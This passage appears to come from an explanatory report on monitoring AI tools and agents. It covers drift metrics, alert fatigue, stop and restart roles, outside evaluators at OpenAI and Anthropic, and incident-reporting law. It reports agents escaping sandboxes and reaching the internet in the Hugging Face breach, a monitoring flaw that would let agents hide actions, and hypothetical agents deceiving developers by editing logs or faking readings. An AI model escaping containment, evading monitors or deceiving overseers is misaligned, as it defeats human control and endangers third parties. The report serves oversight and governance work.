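| Gaps between groups | Each accuracy measure calculated separately for each group | Once outcomes arrive, and later for small groups |
| Overrides | Decisions that went against the tool divided by all decisions in which staff saw its output | The same day |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 people affected | Days to months later |

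Some outcomes take much longer to learn than others. Ward staff know within a day or two whether a patient deteriorated, while a hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days has to wait at least 30 days to check its prediction. A bank may need a year or more to learn which borrowers default, and a cancer that a screening program missed may not be found until the patient's next screening.

Monitoring can't capture every outcome. For example, a bank can't tell from its records how many of the applicants its model rejected would have repaid. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and see whether they repay.

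The tool's success can also distort the figures. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the record shows a false alarm. A hospital should therefore count urgent treatment after an alert as a possible success and have a doctor check some of those cases.

In the meantime, the owner can watch the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides the data into categories and compares the share in each category now (a) with the earlier share (e):

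PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose surgical patients rise from 20% to 40% of a tool's cases, and medical patients fall from 80% to 60%. The population stability index measures this shift by adding a term for each group. The surgical term is 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.139 and the medical term is −0.2 × ln(0.75) = 0.058, which gives a total of 0.196 before rounding the terms. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means the mix is stable and a value over 0.25 means it has shifted a lot. This change falls between the two, so it deserves a closer look.

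A shift in inputs doesn't prove that the tool has got worse, because it may handle the new patients just as well. Assuming that the tool still works because its inputs look the same is more dangerous, since their meaning can change. For example, a new treatment can make a once-alarming test result harmless. To check accuracy more quickly, experts can judge a random sample of recent cases without seeing the tool's output.

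Gaps in a tool's performance between groups are hard to measure when a small group produces few cases. Suppose a hospital's tool catches 160 of 200 deteriorating patients in one group (80%) and 26 of 40 in another (65%). The gap is 15 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so chance could explain it. The hospital should keep collecting data and review the smaller group's 14 missed cases now, since the records might show an obvious shared cause. It should also measure illness directly, rather than through a stand-in such as spending, because a group that receives less care will cost less even when its members are just as ill.

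Hospitals need to count two kinds of override separately. If staff often dismiss the tool's alerts, the tool may be raising too many false alarms. If they often treat patients as urgent when it raised no alert, it may be missing urgent cases. The hospital can later check which overrides were right. A 10% override rate is much stronger evidence against the tool if staff turn out to have been right in most of those cases.

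People can complain about a program only if they know it affected them. Patients may not know that one influenced their care, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the program is working well.

### A tool that drifts: watch, restriction and withdrawal

Take a hospital where about 200 ward patients deteriorate each month, and suppose its prediction tool catches 80% of them in time. Before the tool, nurses used a paper chart that scored pulse, breathing and blood pressure. It caught 65% with about as many false alarms. The figures are invented. The hospital sets three rules in advance:

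- *Watch* if the stability index exceeds 0.1 or the tool catches fewer than 150 of 200 deteriorating patients in a month. The clinical safety officer reviews the missed cases each week.
- *Restrict* if the tool catches fewer than 60% in any patient group over two months. Staff in that group return to the chart.
- *Withdraw* if the tool catches fewer than 65% of the patients it still covers over two months, because the chart would then do better.

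The restriction threshold is 60%, lower than the chart's 65%, because a group may have only 80 deteriorating patients in two months, so its measured rate can drop by chance. If the tool's true rate for surgical patients were 70%, the measured rate would fall below 60% by chance only about 2% of the time.

| Month | Medical patients caught | Surgical patients caught | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
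| January | 132 of 160 | 28 of 40 | Nothing |
| February | 99 of 120 | 47 of 80 | Puts the tool on watch |
| March | 98 of 120 | 43 of 80 | Restricts it once the figures are ready on 10 April |
| April | 90 of 120 | Chart in use | Keeps the restriction |
| May | 78 of 120 | Chart in use | Keeps the restriction |
| June | 72 of 120 | Chart in use | Withdraws it once the figures are ready on 10 July |

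In February, the hospital takes over another hospital's surgery, and the share of surgical patients rises from 20% to 40%. The index reaches 0.197 within days, so the watch starts before anyone knows whether accuracy has changed. The system catches 146 of 200 patients that month, which confirms the concern.

By the end of March, the tool has caught 90 of 160 surgical patients (56%) over two months, so the surgical wards go back to the chart. The hospital keeps using the tool for medical patients, where it still catches more than 80%. If the hospital had looked only at the overall figure for March, about 70%, it would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

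The second problem begins in April, when doctors on the medical wards stop ordering a daily blood test that the tool relies on. The software fills each gap with the patient's last result, so no field goes blank and the values look normal. The problem shows up only in the outcomes. The tool catches 150 of 240 medical patients (62.5%) in May and June, and the hospital withdraws it. A check on the age of each test result would have found the cause in April, so the hospital should add one before it considers bringing the tool back.

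During the two-month wait in February and March, the chart would have caught about 104 of the 160 surgical patients, 14 more than the tool did. A shorter wait would lead to more restrictions caused by chance. A better solution is for nurses to fill in the chart alongside the tool during a watch. This gives them more work for a few weeks, but patients keep the protection of the older method while evidence is gathered.

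The watch has to require little enough work for staff to accept it, because a tool that still catches 80% of cases has roughly a one-in-three chance of triggering the monthly rule at least once a year.

### Rules that require a system to stop

A hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs would also have to follow federal rules on AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's policy with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to such uses, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and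 a way for people to appeal. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must stop using the AI.

The memorandum doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a tool that misses 35% of cases doesn't break the rule for that reason alone. Agencies therefore need their own numerical thresholds. An agency may have to switch off even an accurate tool if nobody is monitoring it, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The rule doesn't bind private hospitals.

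NIST's guidance on managing AI risk is voluntary but applies more widely. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility, and set up working mechanisms, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Its suggestions include planning backups, regularly reviewing the thresholds for deactivation, working out what else depends on the system, keeping records for later investigation, and setting criteria for returning a repaired system to use.

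Backups are easy to neglect when a tool works well. In the example, the hospital could withdraw its tool safely because the nurses still knew how to use the chart. After five years without practice, they might have forgotten how, and the hospital could end up keeping a bad tool because it had no replacement. Regular drills with the chart would prevent this and would take a few hours of nurses' time.

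### Alert fatigue and automatic approval

Both kinds of monitoring depend on people paying attention. Alert fatigue sets in when staff see so many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, that they respond more slowly or stop responding. A related problem is automatic approval, in which a reviewer who has to approve each decision gradually stops checking. In both cases the records may look healthy, because someone has acknowledged every alert and signed off every decision.

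The owner can detect alert fatigue by comparing how staff respond with how accurate the alerts are. Suppose a hospital tool raises 300 alerts a month, and 75 of them are real. In January, staff act on 240 alerts, including 70 of the real ones. In June, they act on 150, including 45 of the real ones. The alerts are as accurate as before, so the staff or their workload must have changed, and 25 more patients a month who need a response don't get one. If the alerts had also become less accurate, the hospital would need to fix the tool before retraining anyone.

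Response times give an earlier hint. Staff who take longer to open each alert as a shift goes on, or who close several within a few seconds, are probably not reading them. The hospital should check staffing before blaming anyone, because two nurses covering a ward meant for four will produce the same pattern.

Automatic approval is harder to spot because a high approval rate may be correct. Suppose an engineer approves all 500 of an agent's commands in a week. If 2% of the commands were bad, an engineer who catches 80% of bad commands would reject about eight on average, and would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of rejecting none. If only 0.1% were bad, the same engineer would reject none in about two weeks out of three. The approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many commands are bad.

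A company can find out whether the engineer's review is working by planting harmless but clearly wrong commands in the queue. If the engineer approves 17 out of 20, the review isn't working. Approval times that stay the same for simple and complicated commands also suggest that it isn't.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring system sent people few alerts. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the system analysed tens of millions of coding runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, or about seven a day, and none at the highest severity. Many came from deliberate attempts to provoke the agents. Such exercises keep reviewers in practice, but they may teach them to assume that the next alert is another exercise. Reviewers should treat every alert as real until they finish examining it.

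A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the automated layers are closing the right cases. An automated investigator could dismiss nearly every case, just as a tired engineer could approve nearly every action. The company can check this by having people review a random sample of the cases the investigator closed, without telling them what it concluded.

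## Who reviews a flagged system and who can stop it

The people who know most about a flagged case often have the least authority over it. An on-call responder who can read the logs may hesitate to stop an expensive test, and the board committee that can block a release may never hear about the logs.

| Reviewer | What they can know | What they can do | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | The alert and the system's recent activity | Pause a run or cut off its network access | Sees one case, not the pattern |
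| Product or research lead | What the system is for and how it normally behaves | Change, restrict or suspend it | Owns the deadline that a stop would delay |
| Internal safety body | Test results and flags from several teams | Advise against a release, or refuse it | Depends on what the teams submit |
| Board committee | Summaries from management | Delay or halt a release | Part-time, and far from the evidence |
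| Outside assessor | Whatever the contract covers | Report and publish findings | Can rarely stop anything |
| Regulator | Reports, complaints and documents it demands | Investigate, sue or order changes | Often arrives after the harm |

### Reviewers at OpenAI, Anthropic and a hospital

OpenAI's internal safety body is the Safety Advisory Group, the leaders who review a model's abilities and safeguards before release. The company's Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, doesn't give the group this job. OpenAI published the second document in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, and it risks penalties under California's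 SB 53 if it violates that document. The group's role therefore depends mostly on OpenAI keeping its own promise.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the group and belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business. It can require safeguards and halt releases, and its only duty is to the nonprofit's mission. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, and as of September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee that agents had been escaping their sandboxes before the Hugging Face breach. The committee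 mainly reviews releases, so it could easily miss a danger that arises during a test.

Anthropic has relied more on one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's October 2024 policy, the officer approved training and deployment decisions together with the chief executive and received anonymous staff reports of policy breaches. Anthropic also has an executive risk council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

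Hospitals usually divide the work between a person and a committee. In England, the DCB0160 standard requires health organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The committee decides whether to restrict a tool. It can see what happened to patients on the hospital's own wards, which the vendor usually can't. But it will often have to withdraw a tool without knowing why it failed, because it can't see the tool's training data or its failures at other hospitals.

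### Who should review, stop and restart

The team that built or runs a system is best placed to tell a broken test from a dangerous model. It also has the most to lose from a stop, and it may have grown used to the behaviour that caused the alert. Outsiders can think of tests the team would not, but they also make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had set up cyber tests in a way that let models act beyond the intended boundaries. It is reasonable for the team to investigate and for someone outside it to decide whether to close the case.

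One person can decide faster than a committee, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible, but a committee is harder to pressure and less likely to share one person's blind spot. The better choice depends on whether the decision is to stop or to restart. Suppose five people watch a system, and each has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger, independently of the others. If any one of them may stop the system, there is a 97% chance that someone will. If three must agree, the chance falls to 50%. However, letting any one person stop the system also leads to more unnecessary stops. If each person has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a sound system in a given month, someone will do so in about 23% of months.

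Requiring two reviewers to agree on a restart is safer than relying on one. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a system that is still dangerous, the chance that both do is 4%. The figure is this low only if they judge independently, so the second reviewer should look at the evidence before hearing the first one's opinion.

Whether to stop a system before reviewing it depends partly on how much harm waiting could do, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Stopping a system can also destroy evidence. When agents crashed an internal server in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and the rebuild wiped the message board the agents had been using. A responder should therefore save the logs first if that takes seconds, but shouldn't leave an agent running inside someone else's network to study it. If a prediction tool is slowly getting worse, reviewing first is usually fine, because another day adds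 little harm and staff may need time to bring back the older method.

Restarts get less attention than stops, but the July incident shows that they deserve more. OpenAI patched the server after the crash on 4 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found another route to the public internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The patch had repaired the server, but the agents were still looking for ways out. A restart should require a written explanation of the cause and a test showing that the repair works, including against the behaviour that caused the failure.

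OpenAI took a more gradual approach that summer with a different model, which was built for long tasks. It had paused internal use of the model after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company then restored only limited access. A limited restart is a good default because it can show whether the repair works while a failure would do less harm.

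Staff will hesitate to stop a system, though, if strict restart rules make them expect every stop to last a month. The protocol should set a date for the restart decision as soon as someone stops the system, even if the decision on that date is to keep it off for longer.

### Why people who hold the evidence may keep quiet

A developer's own logs are often the best evidence that its system is dangerous. But reporting that evidence can delay a product, lead to a lawsuit and help competitors, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Newman and colleagues note that governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety, for much the same reason. The same conflict exists inside the company, where an engineer who reports a fault may delay a manager's launch.

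One remedy is to protect staff who speak up. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law's protection doesn't extend to reports made to private outside assessors, who may be best able to understand a technical warning.

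A dispute at OpenAI shows why that gap matters. In October 2026 the company fired three employees who worked on safety, for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals. But whatever the company intended, staff will say less to assessors if they believe that talking to them could get them fired.

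### How outside assessors gained more access

Outside testers used to work largely on the developers' terms. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it said that nobody should regard either model as audited. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post. METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of several companies, none of which had the right to approve it.

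OpenAI gave outside researchers closer access in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

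On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews.

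The companies and the evaluators therefore had to negotiate the terms themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. For instance, a new training method might be commercially valuable and also make a model harder to monitor.

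### What Anthropic has arranged

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and it compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.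 This comparison makes METR look more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

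In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold. A reviewer who is free to publish such a disagreement gives outsiders an independent judgment, which the developer's own report can't provide.

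However, outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader scope than the narrow redactions it described in October. But METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and describe the important ones, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. They didn't know this after the summer pilot at OpenAI.

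### What OpenAI has agreed

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of the terms, quoting OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
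| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Not stated | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
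| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, described only as "deep access" | Not stated | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a warning without anyone noticing, but the public may learn only that some kind of warning exists.

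Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The article also reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees can have substantive conversations with Apollo. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

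OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says it is giving assessors access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

The critics are right about the pledge, since someone with no Slack access and a list of approved colleagues isn't working much like an employee. The studies still have value because Apollo and METR are examining very important questions, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the largest omission for a red-flag protocol, because the June alert exposed a weakness in how people responded as well as in the model.

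Fuller access wouldn't solve everything. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Assessors who depend on developers to invite them back also have a reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about what to write and redact.

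### Oversight that doesn't need an invitation

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially independent of it. This helps, but the company still chooses them. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite evaluators. A required audit can still be weak if the developer picks the auditor and limits its access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. A law could make those conditions mandatory.

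The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts independent of AI providers. The panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it doesn't need the developer's permission to do so. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the panel doesn't work inside the companies, so it could easily miss a danger visible only in internal logs. Assessors embedded in the companies would cover some of that gap if they could pass evidence to the panel.

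Courts can also force companies to disclose evidence, but this happens late. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may change what the company does next, but it can't stop an agent that is already misbehaving.

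### Roles for a mid-sized deployer

A company of 500 people that buys a coding agent and a few prediction tools can separate the person who stops a system from the people who restart it, even though it won't have a safety advisory group or six embedded researchers. It can also give staff a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. The assignment of roles below is an example. In a hospital, the clinical safety officer would be the reviewer.

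| Role | Who holds it | May do alone | Must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | A trained engineer, with a deputy, whenever the system is running | Pause the system or cut off its network access | Save the logs and call the reviewer within 30 minutes |
| System owner | The manager whose team uses the system | Restrict or suspend it | Explain its normal behaviour, and leave closing the flag to the reviewer |
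| Reviewer | The security lead, who doesn't report to the owner | Keep the system stopped | Record the likely cause within two working days and set a date for the restart decision |
| Second approver | A senior manager with no stake in the system's deadline | Refuse a restart | Examine the evidence separately, and approve a restart only if the reviewer also agrees |
| Chief executive | The chief executive or a named deputy | Withdraw the system permanently | Find the money and staff for a backup, and report any attempt to overrule a stop to the board |
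| Board contact | A director who isn't an executive | See any record and order a stop | Read every red flag and restart decision each quarter |
| Legal lead | The company's senior lawyer | Notify authorities and the vendor | Check on the day of the flag whether the law requires a report |
| Staff contact | An outside reporting service | Pass an anonymous report directly to the board contact | Tell the employee within a week what the company is doing |
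| Outside reviewer | A specialist with no financial tie to the vendor | Send findings to the board without management's edits | Recheck a sample of closed cases once a year |

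## Signs that must by law be reported

The law usually doesn't require a report when a red flag appears. The main laws on reporting AI incidents cover a short list of events, most of which involve a death, an injury or very large damage. An alert from a monitor or a rise in a tool's error rate is rarely enough by itself to require a report.

### What each law covers

The EU's AI Act contains three reporting duties. Two concern *high-risk systems*, a legal category that includes many AI tools for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The third concerns *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign and use to show that they comply with the Act.

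The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

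Both state laws define a *critical safety incident* in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A *catastrophic risk* comes true. This means a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
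- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

| Rules | What is reportable | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the authority can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incidents | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Order the system's withdrawal or recall |
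| AI Act: systems presenting a risk | A high-risk system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider, to the same authority; organisations using the system must also report | Immediately for providers; "without undue delay" for users | Evaluate the system and order its correction, withdrawal or recall |
| AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The model's provider, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Demand documents, evaluate the model, and restrict or recall it |
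| Code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | The same as for general-purpose models |
| SB 53 | The four critical safety incidents | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Review the report and pass it to other parts of government |
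| RAISE Act | The same four | Frontier developers, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | The same, and write further reporting rules |

EU authorities can take a system off the market, but neither California's nor New York's law gives the office that receives the reports power to stop a model. The states' attorneys general can sue a developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, California's maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

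The two states also count their deadlines from different points. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident. Suppose staff find logs on 3 March that make it reasonable to believe a model deceived them, and an investigation confirms this on 20 March. The New York report is due on 6 March. The California report is due on 18 March if "discovers" means forming a reasonable belief, or on 4 April if it means confirming the incident. A company subject to both laws should record when it first had each piece of evidence and follow the New York deadline.

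### What the EU has postponed

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported, with deadlines ranging from 2 to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the 2028 date to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

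Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, so a lawyer could argue that its start date did not change. This makes little practical difference, because the article applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that define them take effect later. The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

Companies also lack settled guidance on what counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared, so companies should treat the draft as provisional.

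In the EU, the vendor of a hospital's AI tool will usually file the report. Once the duties apply, a hospital must tell the vendor and the authority about any serious incident it identifies, and it must suspend a tool that it has reason to think presents a risk. If the tool is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because the EU's rules on medical devices already require reports of deaths and injuries. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a report from a hospital or a company that merely uses a coding agent. Anyone may submit one, but the state offices can choose whether to review it.

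### Triggers based on harm and triggers based on events

Most of these triggers depend on harm, so a developer doesn't have to report until someone has suffered it. A few apply whether or not harm has followed, including the deception trigger in SB 53, the AI Act's duty on systems presenting a risk and the code of practice's rule on cybersecurity breaches. Gomez and colleagues identify the SB 53 trigger as the only one in current law that works without confirmed harm, which is nearly right if only incident reports are counted.

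Deception must be reported only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that edits a log to hide a failed coding task has deceived its developer, but it probably hasn't met that test. An agent that fakes normal readings while it breaks into other companies' networks comes much closer. The developer itself judges whether the test is met, and it has commercial reasons to decide that it isn't.

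The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so the event must already be a critical safety incident. Except in cases of deception, an event qualifies only if someone has already died or been injured, or a catastrophe has occurred. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a developer to report a stolen model today even if it expects the model to kill people tomorrow.

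Harm is also hard to define. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a developer can apply the AI Act's wording on fundamental rights, someone has to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in the developer's data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

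The argument for waiting until harm occurs is much weaker for the rare, serious events that suit an always-report rule. Waiting gives officials a small number of clear cases instead of hundreds of reports about odd behaviour. But an initial report in California needs only four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An unnecessary report therefore takes the developer and the state very little work, whereas they could lose their only chance to warn likely victims if a necessary report is missing.

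### Stolen weights with no known victim

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model, which is on sale in Europe and the United States. The developer does not know who took them and has seen no sign yet that anyone has used them.

| Rules | Is a report due? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incidents | No | None of the listed harms has occurred |
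| AI Act: systems presenting a risk | Probably not | Copying a model doesn't by itself make a customer's high-risk system more dangerous |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Unclear | The definition of a serious incident depends on harm |
| Code of practice | Yes, within 5 days | The code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody has died or suffered bodily injury |
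| RAISE Act | No | Same reason as SB 53 |

Only the voluntary code clearly requires a report. This is a bad result, because a warning would probably help most in the first few days after a theft, and the developer is unlikely to see what the thief does with the model. Even if the thief used it to steal $200 million from banks, the developer would not have to file a report in either state unless someone was hurt, because the damage would be less than $1 billion.

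SB 53 does not require developers to report thefts that lead only to property damage. Gomez and colleagues describe the law as covering these thefts, but that wider definition is in the chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees the law protects.

A large developer could close the gap for itself by promising in its safety framework to report any theft of weights within three days. Both state laws require large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, so a company that broke this promise could face a penalty. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from its Frontier Governance Framework, includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

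### Models that a company never sells

Even the EU code might not have applied if only the developer's own staff had used the stolen model. The July breach at Hugging Face raised this problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Europe's rules may not cover that model, because the duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market.

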